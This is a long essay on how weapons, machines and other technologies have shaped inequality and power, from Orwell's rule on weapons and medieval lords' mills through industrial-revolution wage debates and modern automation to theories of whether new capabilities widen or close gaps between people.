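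A large army may also be a product of autocracy. Reason's *Marxists* (1985), which compares the number of full-time soldiers per 1,000 people in communist and other countries, argues that a regime's structure shapes its army. If so, a high participation ratio can mean that the government is good at compelling people.

### Mass war and the fortunes of the rich

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), Scheidel argues that only four kinds of violent event have greatly reduced economic inequality over thousands of years: mass-mobilisation war, revolution, state collapse and plague. His best evidence that war reduces inequality comes from the twentieth century. LSE's *Book Review* (2018) reports that in most European and Western countries the share of income going to the very top fell far more during the war periods than in the peace that followed.

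War could have this effect in two ways. Governments that demanded sacrifice from everyone had a strong case for taxing the rich, and First Things' *War and Inequality* notes that the top US income tax rate reached 94% in 1944. This is close to Andreski's mechanism. War also destroyed fortunes, whatever soldiers wanted. In Japan, where family conglomerates had dominated the economy, economic upheaval reduced incomes from capital, and inflation then wiped out much of what was left. Andreski's mechanism explains little of that fall, because Japanese conscripts had little chance to bargain with their wartime government.

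The world wars are hard to reconcile with Orwell's rule. Countries fought with the tanks, battleships and bombers that he called tyrannical, yet inequality fell sharply, and a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage during the First World War. Even with costly weapons, governments still depended on ordinary people, because they needed millions to serve in the forces and millions more to make the equipment.

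The two wars killed tens of millions of people, and they reduced inequality partly through general ruin, in which the rich had more to lose. If a rich family's income falls from 100 to 40 and a poor family's from 10 to 8, the ratio drops from ten to five, but both are worse off. Scheidel also accepts that violent shocks did not always reduce inequality and that the reductions were generally short-lived. Wars without mass mobilisation could increase inequality, as they seem to have done in ancient Southwest Asia.

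### Nuclear weapons

Orwell feared that the atomic bomb would complete the trend towards despotism, because only three or four countries could afford to make it. He predicted that two or three super-states would tacitly agree not to use it on one another. They would rule the world between them in "a peace that is no peace", and the exploited would lose all power to revolt.

He was right that the nuclear powers would avoid using the bomb on one another, but it spread more widely than he expected, and nine countries had it by 2006. The bomb also did not prevent revolt. Most European colonies in Asia and Africa became independent in the thirty years after he wrote, including many that belonged to Britain and France, which both had the bomb by 1960. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it broke up in 1991.

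Nuclear weapons are of little use against a crowd in the ruler's own capital, so a government needs soldiers and police who obey it to stay in power at home. Countries with nuclear weapons have included stable democracies and harsh dictatorships, so the most expensive weapon in history has not produced one kind of rule.

Nuclear weapons and missiles may have had a slow, indirect effect on who rules, because they reduced the need for mass armies. *Bringing the Military Back In* notes that world military spending rose sharply after the 1990s, even though the number of soldiers fell somewhat. If Andreski was right, governments that rely on a few specialists with costly equipment have less reason to make concessions to everyone else. In established democracies, though, people have kept the vote long after mass armies shrank.

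### Price or organisation?

Organisation explains these outcomes better than price. American rebels and the tsars' serfs carried much the same kind of gun, but the rebels had their own assemblies and officers, while the serfs served under officers appointed by the tsar. Price still matters because it affects who can organise an independent force. Members of a forager band can act against a bully at once because they already own weapons, whereas rebels could not build a battleship in secret. Orwell's rule therefore holds in a weaker form, in which cheap weapons give common people a chance if they can also feed, pay and command their own forces.

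Drones and autonomous weapons could be cheap and still reduce the need for soldiers. Rebels and poor countries can afford small drones built from commercial parts, which by Orwell's rule should help the weak. But Onorato and colleagues mention drones among the technologies that may make mass armies less necessary, and weapons that choose their own targets could reduce the need for soldiers further. A ruler who has them needs fewer people who might refuse to fire on a crowd or expect the vote in return for their service. If such weapons are cheap, rebels can buy some, but a government can buy far more and no longer has to recruit anyone to carry them.

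## Who owned the machines and who gained

Most people who worked at a loom or ate bread made from a mill's flour did not own the equipment, just as conscripts carried muskets that their officers controlled. If ownership decides who gains, owners should have kept most of the extra output from new machines, and everyone else should have gained little.

### The lord's mill

Before watermills replaced hand mills, women ground grain by hand for hours every day, according to UK Flour Millers, a trade association. A watermill was much faster but cost more than a peasant family could afford. Many lords who owned one claimed *suit of mill*, the right to make people on the manor grind their grain there and leave part of it as a toll. *Hand-Mills to Wind Turbines* cites cases in which serfs paid a thirteenth of their grain and free men a twenty-fourth.

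In a 1935 essay, the French historian Marc Bloch made the watermill a famous example of class power. In his account, the machine was ancient but became common only in the Middle Ages, and lords helped it spread by forcing tenants to use it and confiscating hand mills.

St Albans, north of London, fits this account well. According to Victoria County History's *The city of St Albans* (1908), the townspeople rebelled in 1274 against having to use the abbot's mills, and royal judges ruled against them. They insisted on using hand mills in 1313–14 and lost again. In 1327, after besieging the abbey, they won some self-government, but the agreement didn't settle their milling rights. Five years later they had to surrender their deed of liberties, their seal and their common chest, and agree to pay £48 a year to grind their own barley. The abbot paved a floor with confiscated millstones, which rebels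 tore up during the Peasants' Revolt of 1381. They also won the right to use hand mills, but only temporarily. As late as 1455, the abbot's bailiff seized the stones of an illegal horse mill at nearby Watford, according to Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling*.

Later historians have corrected Bloch on several points. *The Myth of Mills* (2025) traces the watermill's spread back to Antiquity, so medieval lords cannot have started it. Winter (2026), in *Economics, politics, and custom at the country mill*, reviews a dispute about who owed suit of mill, the duty to grind grain at the lord's mill. Richard Holt thought that it bound only unfree tenants in England, but John Langdon showed that it bound many free ones too. Langdon also estimated that manorial mills made up only about 40% of the milling sector south of the Humber in the fourteenth century. At Wharram Percy in Yorkshire, two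 manorial mills claimed suit, but archaeologists found pieces of hand mills across the village, which suggests that many women ignored the rule.

Tenants could also bargain. In parts of medieval Hainaut, now divided between Belgium and France, people could take their grain elsewhere after waiting a day and a night at the lord's mill. In 1447 the villagers of Féron refused to pay taxes until their lord's mill worked properly.

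Winter's own study, of Bovey Tracey in Devon, makes it possible to separate the value of a mill from that of the monopoly. The lord of the manor owned the watermills and usually let them to a miller. The miller's rent rose from about £40 a year in the 1590s to £150 in the 1680s, while the fee the lord owed the Crown stayed below £5. Inflation explains part of the rise, and from the early seventeenth century £50 a year went to a charity. But would-be millers bid against one another for the lease, so much of the profit went to the lord rather than the miller.

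Nobody could be compelled to use a rival mill at Pullabrook, on the same manor. According to a claim made in 1689, it had been worth only £18 to £20 a year. It may have been smaller or in a worse place, so the comparison is rough. But the Bovey millers said they would pay more rent if everyone obeyed the suit, which suggests they were paying for captive customers as well as machinery. In the 1690s the lord bought the Pullabrook mills, demolished them and put a clause in the estate's lease forbidding rebuilding.

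### Marx and the factory owners

Karl Marx wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam mill one with an industrial capitalist. St Albans does not fit this claim well, because the feudal lord there confiscated hand mills.

Marx's argument in *Capital* (1867) depends more on who owns the machines than on what type they are. Workers who own no land, tools or machines have to sell their labour to somebody who does. Suppose a spinner works twelve hours a day and produces enough in six to cover his wage. The factory owner keeps what the spinner produces in the other six, which Marx called *surplus value*. If machines then make food and clothes so cheap that three hours' work pays for the same standard of living, the owner can keep nine hours' worth. Machines also put people out of work, and competition from the unemployed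 holds wages down.

Marx thought competition would force owners to reinvest much of their profit, because a manufacturer who fell behind would go bankrupt. He expected this investment to strengthen owners' power over workers. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that in Britain it eventually raised wages.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compares output per worker with real wages, which measure what workers' pay can buy. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

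| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% in the middle of the nineteenth. Over the same period, profits' share rose from 20% to more than 40%, and the annual return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

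Allen explains both periods with one model. New inventions increased the demand for capital, meaning not only machines but also houses and streets for the people who moved to the factories. Businesses could not easily substitute labour for this capital, so its owners could charge more for it. Workers on average saved nothing, so all the money for new investment came from capitalists and landlords. Allen estimates that

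I = 0.196P + 0.138R

where I is the share of national income invested, P is the share going to profits and R is the share going to landlords as rent. If profits and rents each take 20%, the country invests 6.7% of its income. If profits take 40% and rents 10%, it invests 9.2%. The shift towards profits therefore helped to pay for more capital, and by the middle of the century capital had caught up with the new technology. After that, further gains in productivity raised wages.

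Allen then removed one cause at a time from the model. If productivity grew only at its pre-industrial rate, inequality did not change. If population stayed constant, wages kept up with output, because the country did not have to equip a growing workforce. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause in wage growth. In Allen's account, owners kept the gain only while capital was scarce, and the scarcity ended because they invested their profits.

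### Did labour's share really fall?

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the figures. He calculates that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and that Allen's own price index implies a wage rise of 18%, not 12%. By his figures, wages still lagged behind output per worker, but by much less.

Other wage series would remove most or all of the gap. Crafts cites one that rose 35% over the same period and another, by Gregory Clark, that rose 46.5%. The first uses the pay of workers hired by the year, which avoids guessing how many days a labourer worked. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either series to Allen's. Allen replies to Clark that even Clark's figures contain a pause in wage growth.

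Crafts' more important objection is about prices. Suppose a mill hand's daily wage buys ten loaves or ten yards of cloth. New machines double the cloth he makes, and the price of cloth falls by half. His wage still buys only ten loaves, but his employer now has to sell twenty yards instead of ten to pay him, so labour's share of the mill's revenue is unchanged. The gain goes to people who buy cloth. Many buyers of British cloth were abroad, and the price of British exports relative to imports fell by more than two-fifths between 1801 and 1840.

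When Crafts measured wages against the prices of what Britain produced, he found that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. In Allen's data, it fell to 44.4%. Crafts agrees that the share going to profits grew, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mainly at the expense of landlords.

Crafts is more convincing on labour's share, because he used the same prices for wages and output. This also matters for Allen's theory, since Allen chose the numbers in his model to fit a fall in that share. Either way, a mill hand's wage bought hardly more bread than before. O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, suggests that the dispute has revived because people use it as a proxy for arguments about AI.

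National averages also hide the losses of the workers who were hit hardest. Handloom weavers' weekly earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and 1830, as too many people entered the trade and power looms began to compete with handlooms.

### What the Luddites objected to

The Luddites, whose name now means people who dislike technology, broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. Many of them worked with machines every day. In Nottinghamshire they were mostly framework knitters, who made stockings on a type of machine that was more than two centuries old.

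Most of these knitters rented their frames from hosiers or middlemen, and many had to pay the full rent even when work was short. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people who had not served an apprenticeship, or used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the agreed rates.

The croppers of Yorkshire objected to the machine itself. They trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and shearing frames could replace most of them. They first appealed to old laws that restricted machinery in the wool trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

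Trade unions were illegal at the time, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". The government sent thousands of troops and made frame-breaking a capital crime. In January 1813 it hanged seventeen men at York. Some knitters won better rates for a while, and knitters could have prospered with the same frames on better terms. The croppers' trade soon disappeared, and they needed another.

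### The race between education and technology

Industrial Britain had little need for more schooling, and Allen left schooling out of his model. In the twentieth century, schooling became central to who gained from new machines. Workers own their skills even when an employer owns the computers they use, so education gives them something to sell.

In *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008), the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that new technology usually increases the demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges increase the supply. The *college premium*, the extra pay of college graduates over people who finished only high school, rises when demand grows faster than supply. In their model,

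growth of the premium = (growth of demand − growth of supply) / 1.64

The 1.64 measures how easily employers can replace high-school workers with graduates, or the reverse. All the figures below are for graduates relative to high-school workers, in approximate per cent a year.

| Period | Supply | Demand | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1915–1940 | 3.19 | 2.27 | −0.56 |
| 1940–1960 | 2.63 | 1.79 | −0.51 |
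| 1960–1980 | 3.77 | 3.74 | −0.02 |
| 1980–2005 | 2.00 | 3.48 | +0.90 |

American college graduates earned about 89% more than high-school graduates in 1915, 37% more in 1950, 48% more in 1980 and about 85% more in 2005. The last two rows of the table show that demand for graduates grew slightly more slowly after 1980 than in the twenty years before. The premium rose because growth in the supply of graduates slowed. On this evidence, technology had already favoured the educated for decades, rather than suddenly starting to do so with computers.

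Goldin and Katz calculated demand for graduates from the graduate pay premium and the supply of graduates, so their estimate includes everything else that moved relative pay, such as minimum wages and unions. The premium also doesn't measure what company owners gained. Nor does the model easily explain why some workers' pay fell in absolute terms. In the model, better tools for graduates usually raise everyone's pay, because graduates and other workers work together, but men without a high-school diploma earned about 15% less in real terms in the late 2010s than in 1980.

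### Which tasks do machines take?

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain such losses by treating production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. In a simple version of their model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks they do:

wage = s × output per worker

where s is that share. Suppose employers automate some tasks and s falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Output per worker then has to rise by 20% just to keep wages where they were. If the machines are only a little cheaper than the people they replace and output rises by 5%, wages fall by 12.5%. A brilliant machine can therefore be better for workers than a mediocre one that takes the same tasks.

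Technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage, such as maintaining machines or writing software, and this raises labour's share of income. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year, while new tasks added only 0.35%.

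Their later paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), divides American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and birthplace. Wages fell furthest behind in the groups that had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. These relative losses account for 50% to 70% of the change in the wage structure since 1980. The figure covers differences between groups, not the growing gaps within them. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer much of the automation from falls in labour's share of an industry's income, which can have other causes. The result held when they checked for several of these, including imports and market power.

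### *Power and Progress* and its critics

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson apply this reasoning to a thousand years of history in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if new machines make an extra worker more useful and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. An automated warehouse with one watchman has enormous output per worker, but its owner has no reason to hire a second.

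In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, medieval lords and clergy took most of the gains from mills and better farming, and British factory owners took most of the gains from industry until the middle of the nineteenth century. The gains then spread because railways and new industries created jobs, and because workers formed unions and won the vote. Since about 1980, American employers have faced weaker unions and used computers largely to cut labour costs. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that societies can choose which technologies to develop, and that the choice depends on who has power.

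Crafts' data weaken one of their main examples. If labour's share of income did not fall during the industrial revolution, factory owners did not get rich by taking a growing share from workers. The timing is also a problem, because British wages were already growing faster by the 1840s, before Parliament gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and made unions secure in law in 1871. Allen's model produces the rise in wages without any change in bargaining power.

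Bargaining power did have some effect on wages, though. Until 1875, British employers could have workers prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that, after Parliament abolished the offence, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common. *An Analysis of the Changes in British Workers' Real Wages* (2024), which uses more than a century of annual data, reports that wages rose with productivity but that productivity alone explains little of their variation, so bargaining may also have played a part.

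In his review of the book, the economics writer Noah Smith objects that nobody knows how to predict which inventions will replace workers and which will help them. Computers, for example, destroyed typing pools but created millions of jobs in software. This is a good argument against governments trying to choose individual inventions, but a weaker one against broader measures, such as ending tax rules that favour buying a machine over hiring a person.

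### How income divides now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Labour's share has fallen much less worldwide. The International Labour Organization estimated in May 2025 that it went from 53.0% of global income in 2014 to 52.4% in 2024.

A fall in labour's share of income usually widens the gap between households, because ownership of capital is so concentrated. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the company shares held by households.

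Part of the fall in workers' share of American income may be due to accounting. Statisticians now count software and research as investment, which increases the income they attribute to capital. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng argued in 2020 that this change explains the whole long-run decline up to that time. Other economists think that sales have shifted towards a few very profitable companies that spend little of their revenue on wages. If they are right, owning one of the few firms that rivals cannot easily copy matters more than owning machines in general.

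### When owners kept the gain

Owning a machine was most profitable when other people needed it and could not go elsewhere. The lord of Bovey Tracey had this power over his tenants, and he demolished a rival's mill to keep it. The owner of the Pullabrook mills had the same kind of machine but not the same power, and earned much less. Plough owners also did best where good land was scarce and their neighbours had few alternatives.

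Competition could take the gains from machinery away from its owners even when workers had little power. Cotton manufacturers owned the most advanced machines in the world, but their control over the gains was incomplete. They had to cut their prices as rivals installed the same machines, and much of the benefit went to customers.

Workers gained less reliably than customers. Their pay rose when capital became plentiful, when their skills were scarce, or when new tasks replaced the ones they had lost. Unions and better laws increased their share, but could not save a trade like the croppers' once a machine did the same work for less. The gains could also come too late for the workers whose incomes had fallen because of the machines. A weaver who lost half his income in 1820 was probably dead or old by the time British wages caught up with output.

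## Three views of what a new capability does to a gap

Ownership partly explains who gained from mills and looms, but many capabilities, such as reading, a vaccine or an internet connection, are useful to people who own very little. Scholars disagree about how these capabilities affect gaps between people. Some think a new capability benefits those already ahead the most. Others think it opens new gaps, because early users leave their equals behind or overtake people who used to rank above them. Still others think prices fall until nearly everyone has the capability, so any gap is temporary.

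### Technology as an amplifier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama moved to Bangalore in 2004 to start a Microsoft research group that looked for ways to use digital tools against poverty. Projects that worked as pilots failed when the group tried to expand them, because the local organisations were ineffective or people lacked basic skills. Toyama set out a general explanation, the amplification thesis, in his 2011 paper *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*. He argued that technology multiplies the abilities and intentions people already have but cannot replace them where they are missing, so it favours those already ahead. It does this through unequal access, capacity and motivation.

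Access is unequal because technology costs money to buy, run and replace, and because companies design it for customers who can pay. Africa has an estimated 2,000 or more languages, but when Toyama wrote, almost all the software used there was in European languages. People who can't use a product don't buy it, so its makers have little reason to change it.

Capacity is what people bring to a tool, such as education, social skills and contacts. Toyama illustrates it with a thought experiment in which an academic researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village each have 24 hours to raise money for charity, using only a computer with an internet connection. The researcher would raise far more. Since the machines are identical, Toyama concludes that the difference must come from the people.

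People also want different things from the same tool. Toyama reports that when villages got computers, the main users were young men who played games and watched films. Few people took the language or accounting lessons that might have raised their incomes. He doesn't blame them, because well-paid office workers also use their phones mainly for fun, and a farmer whose harvest has always depended more on pests and weather than on his own work may reasonably conclude that effort is pointless. Giving everyone a computer would equalise access but leave these other differences in place.

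In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Toyama adds an argument from recent American history. Over four decades, digital technology spread throughout American life, yet inequality rose sharply. Either technology made inequality worse, or it had little effect, or it reduced inequality but other forces outweighed it. He argues that in all three cases, more technology is not enough. This is a good argument against relying on technology to reduce inequality, but it would hold equally well if technology favoured the poor, so it doesn't support amplification in particular.

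Toyama drew on Philip Agre, a scholar of information studies who had applied the idea to politics. Agre (2002) argues in *Real-Time Politics* that the internet "changes nothing on its own" but can amplify existing forces, which might then change something. These forces often conflict. For example, cheaper opinion research makes elections closer by helping both parties compete for voters in the middle, but it also helps a party that controls district boundaries draw safe seats for itself.

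Agre's version of amplification does not imply that gaps widen. He writes that the internet helps both incumbents and challengers, and that amplified forces can make an institution collapse or split. He contrasts his model with a "reinforcement" model, which predicts that new technology will leave the basic distribution of power unchanged. Toyama's further claim that amplification helps the rich most therefore depends on his three mechanisms.

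### Knowledge and health

Communication researchers had found a similar pattern in what people learn from the news. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that as the media carry more information on a topic, people of higher status learn it faster, so the gap in knowledge grows even though less educated people also learn. Educated people learn faster because they read better, already know more about the subject, meet more people who discuss it and are more likely to seek it out. Newspapers were also written largely for them.

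Polls on space travel fit this hypothesis. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected people to reach the moon rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among those with only a grade-school education, it reached just 38%. The gap therefore grew from less than 20 points to more than 40. But the polls measured belief, which isn't quite the same as knowledge, and the college group in 1965 included more young people.

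Tichenor and colleagues also looked at a 1959 strike that closed the newspapers in one community while a nearby one kept its daily paper. After a week, a researcher gave people in both places an 11-question test on current events. College-educated people outscored those with a high-school education by 1.08 questions where the paper still appeared, but by only 0.44 where it didn't. The hypothesis predicts this, because the people who had been learning the most from newspapers would lose the most without them. But nobody had tested the two communities before the strike, and the one that kept its paper was generally of higher status.

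A gap in knowledge of a simple fact closes once everyone learns it. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the moon landing of July 1969 convinced most people that humans could reach the moon. They thought this case was exceptional, because coverage of most topics fades before less educated people catch up. They also suggested that television might narrow some gaps, since watching it depended less on education.

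The sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan developed a theory of how a gap in health can last even as each particular cause of it fades. They begin with a mistaken claim from 1964, when the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that poorer Americans no longer fell ill more often because sanitation and mass immunisation had removed most of the reasons. The gap was still there in 2005, when American men aged 25 to 64 with less than twelve years of schooling died at a rate of 821 per 100,000, compared with 249 for those with more than twelve years.

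Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, argue that money, knowledge, power, prestige and social connections protect people against almost any disease. A rich family can leave a city during a cholera outbreak, or pay for good food and good doctors when the danger is heart disease. When medicine removes one cause of the health gap, new risks and new treatments give people with more resources another advantage. The theory therefore depends on new diseases, risks, knowledge or treatments continuing to appear. Without them, the gap would shrink as societies dealt with the old causes one by one.

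If the theory is right, resources should matter much less when nobody knows how to prevent or treat a disease. *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities* (Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, 2010) reports that the gap in death rates was wider for causes that doctors rated as highly preventable, such as lung cancer, than for those they rated as hard to prevent, such as brain cancer. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the overall gap, because many theories could explain why the poor die younger in general.

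New treatments can also narrow a gap, because a cure is useful only to people who are ill. Phelan and colleagues call this a "give back" effect. Suppose a disease kills 10 per 1,000 rich people and 40 per 1,000 poor people. A new drug prevents 60% of the deaths among the rich but only 40% among the poor, because fewer of the poor can get it. Deaths per 1,000 fall to 4 and 24. The difference has shrunk from 30 to 20, but the poor are now six times as likely as the rich to die of the disease, up from four times. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the drug had reduced inequality.

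### Early users who pull away

New gaps can open where none existed. Phelan and colleagues report that Americans' smoking had little to do with their education in 1954, when evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was just emerging, but that a sharp difference by education opened over the next 45 years. People with higher incomes used to have higher cholesterol, but came to have lower cholesterol once statin drugs were in wide use. Both new gaps favored people who were already ahead in education or income.

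A capability upsets the older ranking when it rewards something that mattered little before. Ngāpuhi, for example, went from defeat to dominance in the Musket Wars partly because they lived where European ships stopped.

A small early lead can grow because its owner can reinvest the gains, as Ngāpuhi did when captives grew the food that paid for more guns. Suppose two shopkeepers have equal savings, and a new machine lets one of them increase hers by 10% a year while her rival's stay the same. After twenty years she has 6.7 times as much as he does. If he gets the same machine after two years, she is only 21% ahead, and she stays 21% ahead for as long as both grow at 10%.

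Counting life near a harbour as a kind of capacity would make amplification fit such cases too, but if capacity means whatever turns out to help people benefit, the thesis is impossible to disprove. To test it, a researcher has to measure wealth, skill or rank before the capability arrives and see whether they predict who gains.

### The gap as a delay

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the best-known defenders of the view that falling prices will close the gap. He debated it by letter with Joseph Ting, a medical researcher, in *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014). Ting feared that people who could afford technological enhancements would outdo and outlive everyone else. Kurzweil replied that only the rich can afford a technology at first, when it doesn't work very well, and that "by the time a technology is perfected it is almost free." He wrote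 that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, and that by 2014 the world had about six billion of them.

On this view, the rich pay for the early, unreliable versions. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, first published in 1960, Friedrich Hayek (2011) goes further. He argues that rich people who experiment with new ways of living perform a service, without which the poor would advance much more slowly. But he admits that progress guarantees nothing to any particular person, and says that some must always lead while the rest follow.

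Diminishing returns are another reason to expect people to catch up. A first phone changes a family's life more than a third one does, so a cheap phone may help the poor more than the rich. In his magazine column, Toyama concedes that something like this may be happening between countries, since by one estimate global inequality fell over the twenty years in which mobile phones spread. But he says most of the fall came from growth in China and India, where the benefits of technology were unevenly shared.

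In *What potent consumer technologies have long remained inaccessible?*, TsviBT (2026) defends the falling-price view and asks what would disprove it. The best counterexample would be a powerful technology that many people wanted and companies could have made cheap, but that mainly benefited the very rich for several decades. Candidates include IVF, which can cost around $20,000 for one baby, and the Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service. None is a clear counterexample. IVF falls short of the $50,000 that TsviBT would count as definitely expensive, and the terminal may be expensive only because its owner keeps it scarce. But TsviBT excludes anything expensive by nature, such as space travel, so the claim covers only technologies that could become cheap.

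Ting replied to Kurzweil that quality would still differ. Even if all phones kept improving, a cheap phone in sub-Saharan Africa that couldn't get online would be much worse than the latest iPhone. Kurzweil's own figures suggest how large the difference could be. In a 2005 chapter, reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* (Alan), he put the lag between early and late users of information technology at about ten years, and expected it to fall to a couple of years within two decades. If a technology doubles in power every year, people ten years behind have tools about a thousandth as powerful as the leaders' tools, and people two years behind have tools a quarter as powerful. As long as the lag stays the same, so does that ratio, however good the cheap version becomes. But a phone that is a thousand times more powerful is not a thousand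 times more useful, so the gap in people's lives may be much smaller.

Even a tool that everyone can afford may put some people out of work. *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment*, a 2015 opinion essay by Michele Loi for the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, makes this argument about drugs or devices that would improve thinking. Loi points out that computers became cheap for everyone, but they made highly skilled people more productive while replacing many office workers, who then had to look for low-paid service jobs. Suppose ten clerks each process ten files a day, and a free tool lets each of them process fifty. If the office still has only a hundred files a day, it needs two clerks, and the other eight lose their jobs even though all ten had equal access to the tool.

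As Loi says, the displaced workers can find other work if higher productivity makes the economy grow, so his argument doesn't prove that cheap tools increase inequality. But it shows that counting users is not enough, because a tool can change the value of a person's work even if that person doesn't use it. Kurzweil also expects incomes to remain unequal. In PBS's *will technology help or hinder*, he says that people will nevertheless be able to get a great deal for free.

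### A test with two people

A two-person example shows the assumptions each view requires. One person has 10 of something useful, such as income, and the other has 20. For two people, the Gini coefficient is the difference between their amounts divided by twice the total, so here it is 10/60, or about 0.17.

| Start | What the capability does | Result | Difference | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | Nothing | 10 and 20 | 10 | 0.17 |
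| 10 and 20 | Doubles both | 20 and 40 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 10 and 20 | Multiplies by 1.5 and 3 | 15 and 60 | 45 | 0.30 |
| 10 and 20 | Adds 10 to each | 20 and 30 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 and 20 | Multiplies by 4 and 1 | 40 and 20 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 15 and 15 | Multiplies by 1 and 3 | 15 and 45 | 30 | 0.25 |

If a capability doubles what two people have, the absolute gap between them doubles but the Gini coefficient stays the same. Relative inequality widens only if the capability multiplies the richer person's amount by more than the poorer person's. If the richer person starts with r times as much as the poorer one, and the capability multiplies their amounts by m₂ and m₁ respectively, the ratio becomes r × m₂/m₁, which is greater than r only if m₂ is greater than m₁.

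Toyama's access mechanism meets this condition, because people without a tool have a multiplier of 1. Motivation can meet it too, if people who are already ahead use the tool more productively. It is less clear whether capacity does. In the fundraising experiment, the researcher would probably raise more than the farmer even without a computer. If the computer took her from $100 to $1,000 and him from $1 to $10, it would have multiplied both amounts by ten. To show that it helped her more in relative terms, Toyama would need to know what each could raise without it.

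The absolute difference between two people's money can matter even when the ratio stays the same. Suppose a boat costs 30 and neither person can afford one at first. After both double their money, the richer one can buy a boat but the poorer one still cannot. The doubling leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged but creates a new gap in what they can do.

The fourth row shows the best case for cheap technology, where a device is worth the same amount to everyone. Relative inequality falls, but the richer person is still 10 ahead. In the fifth row, the poorer person overtakes the richer one, a change in rank that the Gini coefficient cannot measure.

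### How to tell the views apart

Researchers need to follow the same people or groups from before a new capability arrives to tell whether it widens old gaps or creates new ones. If it widens old gaps, those who were already ahead should gain the most proportionally. If it creates new ones, earlier position should be a poor predictor of who gains, or the order should reverse. Comparing users with non-users only afterwards cannot distinguish these cases, because the users may already have been ahead.

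Giving people the same tool separates the effect of access from the effects of capacity and motivation. Ideally, a researcher would give it to randomly chosen people at every skill level and compare them with similar people who did not get it. The tool amplifies existing differences if skilled people improve by a larger percentage, and narrows them if less skilled people do. This trial can't show what happens to people whose jobs disappear, so researchers also need to track the pay and employment of non-users.

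When the gap is measured matters most for the falling-price view. If the better-off adopt something first, the gap in use normally widens before it narrows, so an early survey will seem to support amplification even if the gap later closes. If the gap is only a delay, late users should eventually get the same benefit, not an inferior version of the product. Some gaps close much faster than others. In the United States, richer families' advantage in getting the polio vaccine soon disappeared, while unequal use of the Pap test for cervical cancer, which dates from the 1940s, was still prominent in 2010.

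## How print, medicine and digital devices spread

Mobile money reached almost every Kenyan household within about seven years of its launch. In England, more than four centuries passed between the first printed books and near-universal literacy. Price explains part of this difference, but a capability also spreads faster when people need little skill to use it or when a government brings it to them.

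### Which cities got the printing press

Johannes Gutenberg developed printing with movable metal type in Mainz, on the Rhine, around 1450. For decades few people could copy him. Printers kept secret the exact mix of lead, tin and antimony needed for good type, and the first known printed instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans who had learned from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. A printer who could not make his own type had to buy equipment that cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years.

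Dittmar (2011) reports in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that printers had set up presses in 205 of 1,811 European cities by 1500. Most presses went to places that were already important. Among cities with known populations, those with a press averaged about 24,000 people in 1500, and the rest about 7,000. But chance also mattered, because many printers travelled from town to town looking for financing. Forty of Europe's hundred largest cities still had no press in 1500.

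Cities that got an early press had grown no faster than others in the century before 1500, but they grew faster in the century after. Dittmar controls for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions, and finds that an early press left a city about 21% larger in 1600 than it would otherwise have been. He suggests that printed textbooks of commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping made merchants more skilled. The benefit stayed local because books were heavy and moisture ruined them. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

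Printers may have chosen cities that were about to boom. To rule this out, Dittmar uses distance from Mainz as an *instrumental variable*, something that affected whether a city got a press but, he argues, did not affect its growth in any other way. In his figures, doubling the distance from Mainz lowers the chance of an early press by about 0.04 and the logarithm of growth by about 0.02. If distance mattered only through the press, the effect of a press is 0.02 divided by 0.04, or 0.5. The unrounded figures give 0.58, which would make a city nearly 80% larger, but the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size.

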